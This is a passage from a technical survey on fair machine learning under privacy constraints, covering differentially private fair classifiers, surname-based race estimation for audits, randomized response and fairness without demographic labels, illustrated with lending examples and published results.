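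A positive $\delta$ is another way to avoid the theorem, since an unlikely output can then be possible for one dataset and impossible for a neighboring one. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* uses this to explain why later algorithms don't contradict the theorem. This doesn't explain all of them, because one has a $\delta$ of zero. The theorem doesn't apply to that algorithm because its fairness bound holds only with high probability.

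Even without a privacy requirement, exact fairness can prevent any classifier from being more accurate than a constant one. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) agrees that the theorem is correct despite its faulty proof, and constructs populations in which exact equal opportunity has this effect. The population in the lending example has this property when the bank is group-blind. Agarwal's proof also requires the algorithm to handle any population, including the strange one in step 3. Agarwal leaves open whether a similar result holds for more realistic populations.

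### Protecting only the attribute

*Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2019) presents two algorithms that aim for equalized odds and keep the demographic attribute private. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues had in mind a company that has customers' features and outcomes, and a regulator that has data on their race. The regulator trains a fair model on the combined data and gives it to the company.

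A trained model can reveal race data even if the data was kept secure during training. For example, a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, stores some of its training records in the finished model. If race is one of the features, anyone who receives the model also receives the race of the people in those records.

Jagielski and colleagues therefore apply differential privacy to the attribute. If one person's recorded group changes but their features and outcome stay the same, the probability of any output may change by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. This guarantee is narrower than standard differential privacy, because an outsider might still discover that someone's record was in the training data, or learn their income from the model. The guarantee suits a bank that already has its customers' financial records and lacks only their race.

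### Adding noise to group counts

The simpler algorithm is a private version of the post-processing method by Hardt and colleagues:

1. Train an ordinary classifier without the attribute.
2. Count the training records with each combination of group, true outcome and decision. Two groups give eight counts.
3. Add random noise to every count. Changing one person's group moves them from one count to another, which changes two counts by one each. Noise with an average size of $2/\varepsilon$ people is enough to hide this.
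4. Use the noisy counts to find the most accurate fair adjustment. The adjustment consists of two probabilities for each group, one for approving people the classifier approved and one for approving people it refused.

Step 4 uses only the noisy counts, so it reveals nothing more about individuals' groups. It also slightly widens the permitted gap, because noise in the counts could otherwise rule out the adjustment that would have been best without privacy.

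Let $m$ be the number of records, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of groups, $\gamma$ the permitted gap, and $q$ the share of records in the smallest cell, where a cell is one combination of group and true outcome. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\text{error without privacy}+\frac{24\,|\mathcal A|\,\ln(4|\mathcal A|/\beta)}{m\,\varepsilon}$$

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\gamma+\frac{8\,\ln(4|\mathcal A|/\beta)}{q\,m\,\varepsilon-4\ln(4|\mathcal A|/\beta)}$$

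The extra error depends on the total number of records, while the extra unfairness depends on $qm$, the number of people in the smallest cell. With 10,000 records and a privacy budget of 1, the extra unfairness is on the order of 0.005 if the smallest cell holds 2 percent of the records and 0.1 if it holds 0.1 percent, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The noise distorts measured rates more in small cells because it is the same size in every cell. Suppose the smallest cell contains 200 defaulters and the classifier approves 40 of them, a false-positive rate of 20 percent. Noise that adds or removes two approved defaulters changes the measured rate to 20.8 or 19.2 percent. If the cell has only 10 defaulters and the classifier approves 2 of them, the same noise changes the measured rate to 33 percent or zero.

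The full bounds are much looser. For the 10,000 records, with two groups and 95 percent confidence, they guarantee an error rate at most 2.4 percentage points above that of ordinary post-processing. But the gap could exceed the permitted gap by up to 23 points when the smallest cell has 200 people. The theorem doesn't apply when the smallest cell has 10 people, because every cell needs more than about 20. To guarantee at most five extra points, the smallest cell would need about 830 people.

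These are worst-case figures. A rate measured on a sample is uncertain even without added noise. For a true rate of 20 percent, the typical sampling error in a cell of 200 people is 2.8 points. At a privacy budget of 1, the privacy noise is larger than the sampling error only in cells of fewer than about 35 people. The bounds cover only the records used to make the adjustment, so applying it to new applicants adds sampling error beyond the bounds.

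The method also requires the bank to know every new applicant's group, which may be illegal or impractical. Its error bound is only relative to ordinary post-processing, which does not always find the best fair classifier.

### Adding noise to the reductions method

The other algorithm by Jagielski and colleagues avoids both drawbacks. It is a private version of the reductions method, in which a learner chooses classifiers and an opponent sets penalties for unfairness. To protect privacy, the opponent adds noise to the gaps it measures before updating the penalties. The learner picks each classifier at random, and a classifier's chance of being picked falls quickly as its weighted mistakes increase. The final mixture of classifiers doesn't need the attribute for prediction, and its accuracy is compared with that of the most accurate fair mixture.

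Every round uses some of the privacy budget, so more rounds require more noise in each. If the prices may add up to at most $B$, the algorithm comes within

$$\nu\;\propto\;\frac{B}{q}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,d}{m\,\varepsilon}}$$

of a solution to the game, where $d$ measures how complex the classifiers can be, and the formula leaves out logarithms and the effect of $\delta$. With high probability,

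$$\text{error}\le\text{best fair error}+2\nu\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{gap}\le\gamma+\frac{1+2\nu}{B}$$

The noise in the gap now shrinks with the square root of the number of records rather than with the number itself. With 10,000 records and a budget of 1, as before, the scaling gives 0.5 and 10 instead of 0.005 and 0.1. No gap can exceed 1, so the bound is useless for a dataset of this size. Cutting the noise part of the bound to a tenth takes about 100 times as many records, compared with about ten times for the method that uses noisy counts.

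The ceiling $B$ creates a further problem. Being unfair can save the learner at most 100 points of error, and it pays up to $B$ points for each point of gap. An excess gap of more than $1/B$ is therefore never worth the price, so a higher ceiling makes the result fairer. But $\nu$ grows in proportion to $B$, and the bound on the error grows with it. Suppose $\nu$ is 0.01 times $B$:

| Ceiling $B$ | Most that error can rise | Most that the gap can exceed $\gamma$ |
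|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 points | 22 points |
| 10 | 20 points | 12 points |
| 20 | 40 points | 7 points |

Without privacy, the developer can choose a high ceiling and run the game for enough rounds to make $\nu$ negligible, which only takes more computing time. Extra rounds add noise when training is private, so the developer can't remove the conflict by running the game longer.

### Why seeing the attribute removes the conflict

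If the classifier may use the attribute at prediction time, and fairness only requires equal false-positive rates, the bank can keep the ceiling low. Suppose the false-positive rate is higher in group A than in group B, and the difference exceeds the permitted gap by four percentage points. The bank can ignore its classifier for a random 4 percent of applicants, approving those in B and refusing those in A. This removes the excess, and because it affects only 4 percent of decisions, it raises the error rate by at most four percentage points.

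Closing a gap therefore never adds more than one point of error per point of gap. With two groups, any ceiling above 1 is enough to favor closing it. Jagielski and colleagues set $B$ to the number of groups, which bounds both the extra error and the extra gap by $2\nu$. In the example above, a ceiling of 2 would limit each to four points.

The repair doesn't work for equalized odds, because approving more people in B also raises its true-positive rate. A group-blind bank can't make the repair. Hou and Zhang's limits on the fairness penalty show a similar difference without privacy.

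Jagielski and colleagues also constructed a case that compares the two kinds of classifier more directly. They asked how much the lowest possible error rate can change when one person's recorded group changes, since a private algorithm has to hide that change. The largest possible change is proportional to $1/(\gamma m)$ for group-blind classifiers and to $1/m$ for group-aware ones. With a permitted gap of one percentage point, it is about 100 times as large for group-blind classifiers. The case involves very simple classifiers and covers only how to report the lowest error rate privately, so it doesn't prove that every group-blind method performs worse.

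### What happened on real data

Jagielski and colleagues tested both algorithms on records of about 2,000 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. They varied the permitted gap and the privacy budget, and recorded the error and the remaining gap. In the game-based algorithm, they replaced the learner's random choice of classifier with linear regressions with added noise, which are much faster but lack the same accuracy guarantee.

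The method with noisy counts achieved good combinations of accuracy and fairness at meaningful privacy budgets, but the noisy game did so only at budgets too large to offer useful protection. Jagielski and colleagues calculated that copying each record ten times, to make about 20,000, would give the game the same results at a meaningful budget. Copying leaves the patterns in the data unchanged, so this calculation shows how the noise shrinks as the dataset grows, but not how the algorithm would perform on 20,000 different communities. The records describe places, so nobody's privacy was at stake.

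The results suggest that a ban on using race in prediction becomes much more burdensome for a bank with few records if the bank also wants differential privacy. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) studied private versions of the reductions approach for other goals, including demographic parity and an index of inequality.

### Later methods

Researchers have since tried to protect more than the attribute, or to lose less accuracy. Lowy and colleagues (2023) trained models for fairness and privacy together. Yaghini and colleagues (2023) developed two methods, FairDP-SGD and FairPATE, for finding the best available combinations of privacy, demographic parity and accuracy. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) proposed a private form of post-processing for demographic parity. In *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, Ekanayake,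 Naghizade and Chan (2026) trained a model to hide the attribute from an attacker.

| Method | What it protects | Where it needs the attribute | How researchers measured privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, noisy counts | Attribute | Adjustment and prediction | Privacy budget |
| Jagielski and colleagues, noisy game | Attribute | Training | Privacy budget |
| Lowy and colleagues | Attribute | Training | Privacy budget |
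| Yaghini and colleagues | Whole record | Training | Privacy budget |
| Say and colleagues | Whole record | Adjustment and prediction | Privacy budget |
| Ekanayake and colleagues | Attribute | Training, and as one of the inputs | An attacker's accuracy |

Say and colleagues note that Lowy and colleagues' method has no theoretical guarantee of fairness. A developer who uses it would have to measure the remaining fairness gap after training.

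FairDP-SGD builds on DP-SGD, and FairPATE builds on PATE. In PATE, many "teacher" models, each trained on a separate part of the private data, vote on the labels of other records. PATE then adds noise to the votes and trains a "student" model on the results. According to Ekanayake and colleagues, the accuracy of these methods stayed competitive at moderate privacy budgets but fell steeply at budgets below 2.

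Another method, FairDP, trains a separate model for each group with DP-SGD and combines them so that every group contributes equally. Ekanayake and colleagues report that it has certified limits on the gaps between groups and that it improved the balance of fairness and accuracy on income, credit and face data. Like decoupled classifiers, it needs enough records in every group to train the separate models.

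### Private post-processing for demographic parity

Say and colleagues split the data into two parts with no people in common. They use the first, which includes outcomes, to train a private model that estimates the probability of each outcome. They use the second, which needs only features and group membership, to adjust the decisions. Demographic parity ignores the true outcome, so a lender could include refused applicants in the second part.

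The adjustment starts by adding noise to each group's share of the population. The method then searches for a correction $\lambda_k$ for each outcome $k$, adding noise at every step as in DP-SGD. For a person with features $x$ in group $s$, where $s$ is 1 or −1, the classifier picks the outcome with the highest value of

$$\bar\pi_s\,\bar p_k(x,s)-s\,\lambda_k$$

where $\bar\pi_s$ is the noisy share of the group and $\bar p_k$ is the private estimate of the outcome's probability. With two outcomes, the correction makes approval easier in one group and harder in the other, much like separate thresholds. Since each person is in only one part of the data, the overall privacy budget is the larger of the two parts' budgets instead of their sum.

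The adjustment comes after the noisy training, so it can correct a difference in approval rates that the noise has caused. Say and colleagues proved that the expected gap satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\text{gap}]\;\le\;\rho+C\,\frac{\log N}{\sqrt N}$$

where $\rho$ is the permitted gap and $N$ is the number of people in the second part. The best comparable method without privacy has the same bound apart from the logarithm. The fraction falls from 0.09 with 10,000 people to 0.014 with a million. These figures don't predict an actual gap, because the constant $C$ has no stated value. It also depends on the smaller group's share of the population. The fairness bound holds even if the private model from the first part is poor, so a bank could meet it with very inaccurate decisions.

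In a test on 10,000 synthetic records with six possible outcomes, the private classifier's results were close to those of its non-private counterpart at a privacy budget of 0.46. Say and colleagues then used the Adult dataset of 48,842 census records to predict high income, with sex as the demographic attribute. At budgets of 0.5 and 1, their method made fewer errors than two earlier private approaches, including that of Lowy and colleagues, at a similar or smaller parity gap. Its results were again close to those of the non-private version. Results on Parkinson's disease and credit card data were similar.

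This is the best evidence so far that a developer can achieve fairness, accuracy and privacy together with modest trade-offs. Protecting the whole record is harder than protecting only the attribute, which makes the comparison with Lowy and colleagues more impressive. But the classifier uses each person's sex, which gives it a clear advantage over any method that can't. Say and colleagues leave group-blind prediction, equalized odds and handling several attributes at once to future work. A US lender that may not consider race would need at least group-blind prediction.

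### Hiding the attribute from an attacker

Ekanayake and colleagues train three neural networks at once. A generator rewrites each record as a list of numbers, a predictor uses the list to predict the outcome, and a discriminator uses it to guess the person's sex. The discriminator learns to guess better while the generator learns to fool it. The generator minimizes

$$\alpha\cdot\text{prediction loss}+\beta\cdot\text{fooling loss}+\gamma\cdot\text{parity gap}$$

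where the fooling loss is high when the discriminator guesses well, and the three weights add up to 1. Here $\gamma$ is the weight on fairness. A search procedure adjusts the weights as training continues, which took far less time than trying every combination.

Ekanayake and colleagues measured privacy by training a separate attacker model to predict each person's sex from the finished model's scores. The table compares their method with adding Gaussian noise to the data, one of the four alternatives they tested.

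| Data | Accuracy: adversarial / noise | Parity gap, in points: adversarial / noise | Attacker's accuracy: adversarial / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 83.2% / 82.7% | 1.6 / 7.8 | 67.2% / 68.1% |
| COMPAS | 67.1% / 60.9% | 3.6 / 6.9 | 54.8% / 80.4% |
| Gender pay gap | 91.7% / 88.9% | 1.4 / 11.2 | 65.4% / 79.2% |
| German credit | 81.8% / 81.0% | 2.7 / 4.1 | 62.7% / 81.7% |
| Health spending | 97.6% / 94.3% | 12.6 / 1.8 | 57.2% / 60.4% |

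On the first four datasets, the adversarial method did better on all three measures. On health spending, it had the worst parity gap of the five methods, slightly larger than the 11.9-point gap in the data.

The attacker's accuracy is hard to interpret. Ekanayake and colleagues treat 50 percent as the ideal, but 80.9 percent of people in the COMPAS data are men, so guessing "male" every time would be right more often than the attacker was against either method. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so an attacker who is right 67 percent of the time may have learned nothing. Balanced accuracy would have avoided this problem.

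More importantly, the method has no formal privacy guarantee. One attack failed, but a better one might succeed. Differential privacy's guarantee applies to any attacker, including those using methods nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't cover guesses based on correlated features, which this test measures. Gaussian noise could therefore do badly in the table and still protect people from membership inference, which Ekanayake and colleagues did not test.

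There are also reasons to doubt the accuracy figures. When Ekanayake and colleagues set one of the three weights to zero, the model predicted reoffending in COMPAS with 100 percent accuracy, whereas the ordinary model that Demelius and colleagues trained on COMPAS reached 65 percent. Perfect accuracy suggests that the features revealed the outcome or that the test set included training records. The main results are averages over the five most accurate of 50 settings that met, or came closest to meeting, limits on the parity gap and the attacker's accuracy. This selection probably makes the method look better than it is. On German credit, which has only 1,000 records, accuracy varied by about 12 points between runs, so the advantage of 0.8 points means little.

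### Whether one goal always suffers

Some developers want a private dataset to use for many models, so they generate artificial records that resemble the real ones. *SAFES* (2024) describes a procedure that generates such records with differential privacy and then adjusts them for fairness. The adjustment matters because private generators can make classifiers trained on their records less fair. In tests on several real datasets, the procedure made the results significantly fairer at a reasonable privacy budget.

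Carvalho, Moniz and Antunes (2023), in *A Three-Way Knot*, concluded that improving any one of fairness, accuracy and privacy worsens another. They worked with seven public datasets, ranging from 118 to 48,842 records. In each, they looked for people with a unique combination of features such as age, sex and occupation, and replaced those people's records with artificial ones. They then trained ordinary classifiers and fair ones, including some with the reductions method.

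They measured privacy by the risk of re-identification, meaning how often an artificial record exactly matched a real one on the identifying features. They did not use differential privacy because the one suitable program they found was too slow, so their results don't show how large the drawbacks of differential privacy are.

For each dataset, Carvalho and colleagues found the most accurate, the fairest and the most private solution, and compared the other solutions with each of these. The most accurate solution tended to be less private than the others, but was about as likely to be fairer as less fair. Developers who started from the most private solution could often keep accuracy high, but they lost fairness.

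This comparison makes some loss almost inevitable. Suppose one model is 85.0 percent accurate with a gap of five points, and another is 84.9 percent accurate with a gap of one point. Choosing the fairer model lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A rule that one goal always suffers would be true here, but of little use to the developer because it leaves out the size of the loss.

Carvalho and colleagues' other results are more encouraging than their conclusion. They also picked the solution with the best average rank across all three goals. For most combinations of generator and classifier, this solution was more likely than not to have accuracy within 1 percent of the best. Of the four types of generator, only TVAE produced solutions that came fairly close to balancing all three goals.

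The size of the loss seems to depend mainly on the amount of data and the strictness of the requirements. Say and colleagues found only a small loss on nearly 50,000 records, and the bounds by Jagielski and colleagues shrink as the number of records grows. Both results are encouraging for large groups. But in a dataset of 10,000 records, a group with ten people in one cell benefits little from the other 9,990, because the noise is still large relative to its own counts. In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) showed that developers can achieve good fairness under strict privacy if they accept lower overall accuracy, so they can choose which goal to compromise.

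*FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving this choice to the people responsible for the decisions. Its system trains models with different privacy budgets and fairness limits, then describes the results in ordinary language. A user can ask for "strict" fairness, meaning a gap of at most three points, and "strong" privacy, meaning a budget between 0.5 and 1. The system looks for the most accurate model that meets both limits. Showing users the results of many models uses more of the privacy budget, as publishing every tuning trial does.

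## Working with estimated, noisy or missing attributes

Training for fairness normally requires records of each person's group, and many organizations don't have them. US lenders can ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race only for compliance checks, and applicants can decline to answer. Health insurers lack the information for most members, partly because many people are reluctant to give it. Developers can instead estimate the attribute from other data, ask people to report it through a procedure that randomly makes some answers false, or train without group labels.

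### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the standard method for estimating race in the United States, combines census figures on the racial makeup of people with a given surname and of people in a given area. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), the method came from research on health disparities, and US regulators later adopted it for lending audits. It was used in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers.

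For a person with surname $s$ who lives in area $g$, the estimated probability of belonging to group $r$ is

$$\Pr[r\mid s,g]=\frac{\Pr[r\mid s]\,\Pr[r\mid g]\,/\,\Pr[r]}{\sum_{r'}\Pr[r'\mid s]\,\Pr[r'\mid g]\,/\,\Pr[r']}$$

Suppose group B makes up 20 percent of the country, 50 percent of people with the applicant's surname and 40 percent of the applicant's neighborhood. The term for B is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1, and the term for A is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375. Dividing B's term by the sum of the two gives a 73 percent chance that the applicant belongs to B. This is higher than the estimate from surname or neighborhood alone, because both of those are well above B's share of the country.

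The formula assumes that within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. It also treats everyone with the same surname and area alike, which leads to systematic errors. *STRATA* (2025) cites research showing that the method often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighborhoods as white. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) notes that it can also misclassify a woman who takes the surname of a husband of another race.

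### How estimated groups distort a measured gap

An auditor with such estimates often assigns each person to the likeliest group and then compares approval rates. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) showed how far off the result can be. In its examples, a high-income neighborhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a low-income neighborhood has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where people live, so she counts everyone in the first neighborhood as A and everyone in the second as B.

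The first two rows of the table are Chen and colleagues' examples, and the third is the second with the two groups' approval rates swapped. Each gap is group A's approval rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

| Approved in high-income area: A / B | Approved in low-income area: A / B | True gap | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using probabilities | Gaps the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
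| 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 | −14 to 94 |
| 80% / 70% | 30% / 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 | −6 to 86 |

In the first row, the bank approves everyone in the richer neighborhood and nobody in the poorer one. The auditor counts 30 approved members of B as members of A and 30 refused members of A as members of B, and so measures a 100-point gap in approval rates when the true gap is 40 points.

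Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities directly. Each applicant in the richer neighborhood then counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B. This gives the right answer in the first row, where neighbors get the same decision whatever their group. In the other rows it doesn't, because it assumes that both groups have the same approval rate within a neighborhood. With many records, the error in group $a$'s measured approval rate approaches

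$$-\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf 1[A=a],\,\hat Y\mid Z)\big]}{\Pr[A=a]}$$

where $Z$ is the information behind the estimate, here the neighborhood. The covariance is positive when members of the group do better than their neighbors. The third row is the most worrying for a regulator. There the bank favors A within each neighborhood, and the audit misses more than a quarter of the gap.

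Chen and colleagues found both errors in about 17 million US mortgage applications in which applicants had reported their race. They estimated race from addresses alone, since the public data omit names. Assigning each applicant to the most likely group exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, while using probabilities understated them. The exaggeration grew when they raised the cutoff for assigning a group from 50 to 90 percent probability. The higher cutoff left out 63 percent of applicants. The lower cutoff did better only because two opposite errors offset each other, so it may not do better elsewhere.

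In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved that data of this kind generally can't determine the true gap. The last column of the table follows their approach, which is to calculate every value the data allow. In the second row, the auditor sees 73 approvals in one neighborhood and 27 in the other. Between 43 and 97 of these 100 approvals could belong to A, so the gap could be anywhere from −14 to 94 points. A range this wide is of little use to a regulator, but any single figure within it depends on an assumption the data can't confirm. In case studies of mortgages and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, better proxies and additional assumptions narrowed the range.

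To correct the remaining bias, *ℓBISG* (2026) recommends combining probability estimates with BIRDiE, a method published in 2025 for that purpose. But if women in mixed marriages also differ from others in the outcome an auditor is studying, the errors in classifying them won't average out, and *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* expects the bias to persist even with BIRDiE. *STRATA* cites a 2024 study of small-business lending in which such errors biased measured approval gaps by up to 43 percent.

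### Enforcing fairness only where the estimate is confident

A developer can also use estimated groups to train a fair classifier. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, assumed that a fifth of the records include the attribute and used those records to train a neural network to predict it for everyone else. They ran the network many times with random parts switched off, averaged the predictions for each person, and measured the uncertainty of that average. They then applied the reductions method, enforcing fairness only on people whose predicted group was reasonably certain. In another version, they kept everyone but gave more weight to people whose predicted group was more certain.

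| Training | Census income: accuracy / parity gap / equalized-odds gap | COMPAS: accuracy / parity gap / equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 85.1% / 17.1 / 9.1 | 68.1% / 28.5 / 32.5 |
| True attribute | 82.9% / 0.5 / 1.7 | 63.4% / 3.2 / 4.1 |
| Estimated attribute, everyone | 82.9% / 0.9 / 1.9 | 63.4% / 4.9 / 8.0 |
| Estimated, confident cases only | 83.0% / 0.7 / 1.8 | 67.6% / 8.5 / 7.4 |
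| Estimated, weighted by confidence | 84.6% / 3.2 / 2.7 | 67.2% / 2.7 / 8.3 |

The results in Kenfack and colleagues' table are more modest than their claim that their method beat training on the true attribute in most of their benchmarks. On the income data, the confident-only version and the true attribute gave almost the same results. On COMPAS, the weighted version was 3.8 points more accurate than training on the true attribute and had a slightly smaller parity gap, but its equalized-odds gap was twice as large.

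Their explanation is that a classifier can hardly discriminate against people whose features don't reveal their group, so enforcing fairness on them lowers accuracy without reducing the disparity much. This may be true on average, but it leaves out people who are unusual for their group. For example, a network that predicts sex from hair length would probably classify the qualified women with short hair in the earlier hiring simulation incorrectly or with low confidence.

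### Estimates as new sensitive data

Someone who leaves the ethnicity box blank may object to a company filling it in. The company then holds a sensitive record that the person never provided and probably doesn't know about. The record may also be wrong. If the company assigned everyone with a 73 percent estimate to group B, more than a quarter would be in the wrong group. Estimates also fail more often for some people than others, so every company that uses this method could misclassify the same minority residents of affluent neighborhoods.

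The objection is weaker when an auditor uses the estimates only to calculate group averages and then deletes them. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn, for example, never assigns a member to a single racial group or stores the estimates. The objection is stronger when estimates affect individual decisions, since a wrong guess can then lead a lender to deny someone a loan.

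Kenfack and colleagues also tried training an ordinary classifier only on people whose demographic group was hard to predict, partly because of the ethical risks of inferring it. This reduced the parity gap on the income data from 17.1 to 10.6 points, but barely changed it on COMPAS. The method doesn't fully avoid those risks, because the developer still has to estimate everyone's group to decide which records to keep.

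### Asking for a deliberately noisy answer

Instead of guessing applicants' groups, a bank can ask for them and have some of the answers falsified at random. The disability survey in the first section used this technique, called randomized response. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) traces it to a 1965 paper by Warner and describes its benefit as plausible deniability.

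Randomized response satisfies local differential privacy, which protects each answer before it reaches the organization. For any report $z$ and any two groups $a$ and $a'$, it requires

$$\Pr[\text{report } z\mid a]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{report } z\mid a']$$

With $k$ groups, each person reports their true group with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+k-1)$ and otherwise reports one of the other groups at random. With two groups, the probability of a false report is $f=1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. At a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 2.9$, 5 percent of reports are false with two groups and 21 percent with six.

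Suppose, in the lending example, a program on each applicant's phone flips the reported group with probability $f$ before sending it to the bank. At $f=5$ percent, the bank receives a report of B for 95 of B's 100 low-signal applicants and 20 of A's 400. Of these 115 people, 63 (55 percent) would repay, so the most accurate rule still approves them.

| Flip probability $f$ | Privacy budget | Overall error | Chance of B if approved with a low signal |
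|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no protection | 25% | 100% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 25.2% | 96% |
| 5% | 2.9 | 25.9% | 83% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 26.8% | 69% |
| above 11.1% | below 2.1 | 27% | (approves none) |

Once $f$ exceeds 1/9, fewer than half of the low-signal applicants who report B would repay. The most accurate rule then ignores the reports, and its error is again 27 percent, the same as for the group-blind rule. A bank that wants a strict privacy budget therefore gains nothing by asking applicants for their group, at least for this decision.

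The 83 percent figure follows from the definition of local differential privacy. An observer who knows only that an applicant has a low signal puts the odds of B at 1 to 4. One noisy report can multiply those odds by at most $e^{2.9}$, or about 19, which raises them to 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83 percent. The bank's decision can't reveal more about the applicant's group than the report does, so this limit holds however the bank uses the reports.

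Noise can also make decisions fairer. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) aims to explain experiments in which classifiers became fairer after researchers randomized the attribute in the training data. In the lending example, the most accurate group-aware rule gives B a true-positive rate 27 points higher than A's, and flipping 5 percent of reports reduces this gap to 24 points. When $f$ exceeds 1/9, however, the gap reverses, and A's rate is 13 points higher than B's. A bank that wants equal opportunity at $f=5$ percent can approve about 35 percent of the low-signal applicants who report B. Its overall error is then 26.6 percent, compared with the 26.4 percent it would have with exact attributes.

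### Correcting for the noise

Noise also makes an unfair classifier look fairer than it is. The group-blind bank's true-positive rates are 72.7 percent in A and 60 percent in B, a gap of 12.7 points. When the gap is measured on reported groups, it shrinks to 9.1 points at $f=10$ percent and to 5.1 points at $f=25$ percent, because each reported group contains some people who belong to the other.

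Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, showed how to undo this. The bank chose the flip probability, so it can work backward from the reports. With two groups,

$$\text{true number in B}=\frac{\text{number reporting B}-f\times\text{total}}{1-2f}$$

590 applicants would repay, and at $f=10$ percent an average of 179 of them report B. The formula gives (179 − 59) / 0.8 = 150, the true number of repayers in B. Of the 410 repayers the bank approves, an average of 113 report B, which gives (113 − 41) / 0.8 = 90. So B's true-positive rate is 90 out of 150, or 60 percent.

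In a single survey, the number of flips won't match its average exactly, and dividing by $1-2f$ magnifies the error. The estimate of 150 would typically be off by about 9 people at $f=10$ percent and 21 people at $f=25$ percent. With enough reports, audits can therefore still use data that is too noisy for individual decisions.

The correction works because the flips are independent of everything else about a person. Errors in surname estimates depend on income and neighborhood, so an auditor can't correct them with one known error rate.

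Mozannar and colleagues also proved that if a classifier doesn't use the report and has exactly equal rates across reported groups, it has equal rates across true groups as well. This doesn't hold for approximate equality, as the shrinking gap above shows, or for classifiers that use the report. Their training method therefore has two steps:

1. On half of the records, train a group-blind classifier with the reductions method, as if the reported groups were the true ones.
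2. On the other half, correct the measured rates for the noise. Then adjust the decisions as in ordinary post-processing, so that the true groups have nearly equal rates. The adjustment uses each new applicant's noisy report.

Their limit on the remaining equalized-odds gap is proportional to

$$\frac{C^2}{q^2\sqrt n}\qquad\text{with}\qquad C=\frac{k-2+e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $q$ is the share of the smallest combination of group and outcome. For two groups, $C$ is about 1.06 at a budget of 2.9 and 10.5 at a budget of 0.1. The limit is therefore about 100 times as large at the stricter budget, and offsetting this would take about 10,000 times as many records. In a test on census income data with sex as the attribute, the two-step method left a smaller gap than the first step alone at every privacy level, but it was less accurate.

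Mozannar and colleagues extended the first step to organizations that let people choose whether to disclose their group. The learner trains on everyone, but fairness is measured only on the people who disclosed. This works if, within each group and outcome, people who disclose are approved as often as people who don't. If richer members of B were more willing to disclose, for example, the audit would overstate B's approval rate.

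### Training without any group labels

If a developer has no demographic data at all, it can try to protect whoever the classifier serves worst. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, do this with distributionally robust optimization. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Their method instead minimizes

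$$\mathbb E\big[\max(\text{loss}-\eta,\,0)^2\big]$$

so it ignores people whose loss is below the cutoff $\eta$ and gives extra weight to very large losses. With a cutoff of 0.5, people with losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1. With a suitable cutoff, the method limits the average loss of every group above a chosen size, whoever its members are.

People whom a product serves badly tend to stop using it, so the next version has less data about them and serves them even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues designed their method to address this problem and tested it on a program that suggests the next word in a tweet. Paid testers used the program to retype tweets in African-American and standard American English, then rated it. When the tweets were in African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the program rose from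 70 to 85 percent. Results for standard English were only slightly worse. The testers did not have to speak the dialect, and the researchers simulated the long-term effects.

A large loss can also mean that the record is wrong. If someone repaid a loan but the file says they defaulted, a good classifier will have a large loss on that record, and the method will give it more weight. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) tries to avoid this by using a second model to find patterns in the classifier's mistakes. This model takes each record's features and true outcome as input, and learns to put more weight on regions of the data where the classifier does badly. Training alternates between the second model and the classifier, which trains on the weighted records. The second model was linear, so it couldn't easily single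 out individual records.

Lahoti and colleagues measured how often a random person with the positive outcome scored higher than a random person without it. On census income data, this rate rose from 87.5 to 94.2 percent for the smallest demographic group and from 86.7 to 88.1 percent for the worst-served one. For the worst-served group, it rose from 79.0 to 79.8 percent on law school data but fell from 67.4 to 65.8 percent on COMPAS. They suggest that it fell on COMPAS because the outcome labels are unreliable and the other data predict group membership poorly. A linear model could identify race with only 61 percent accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90 percent on the income data.

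### Whether the help reaches the right people

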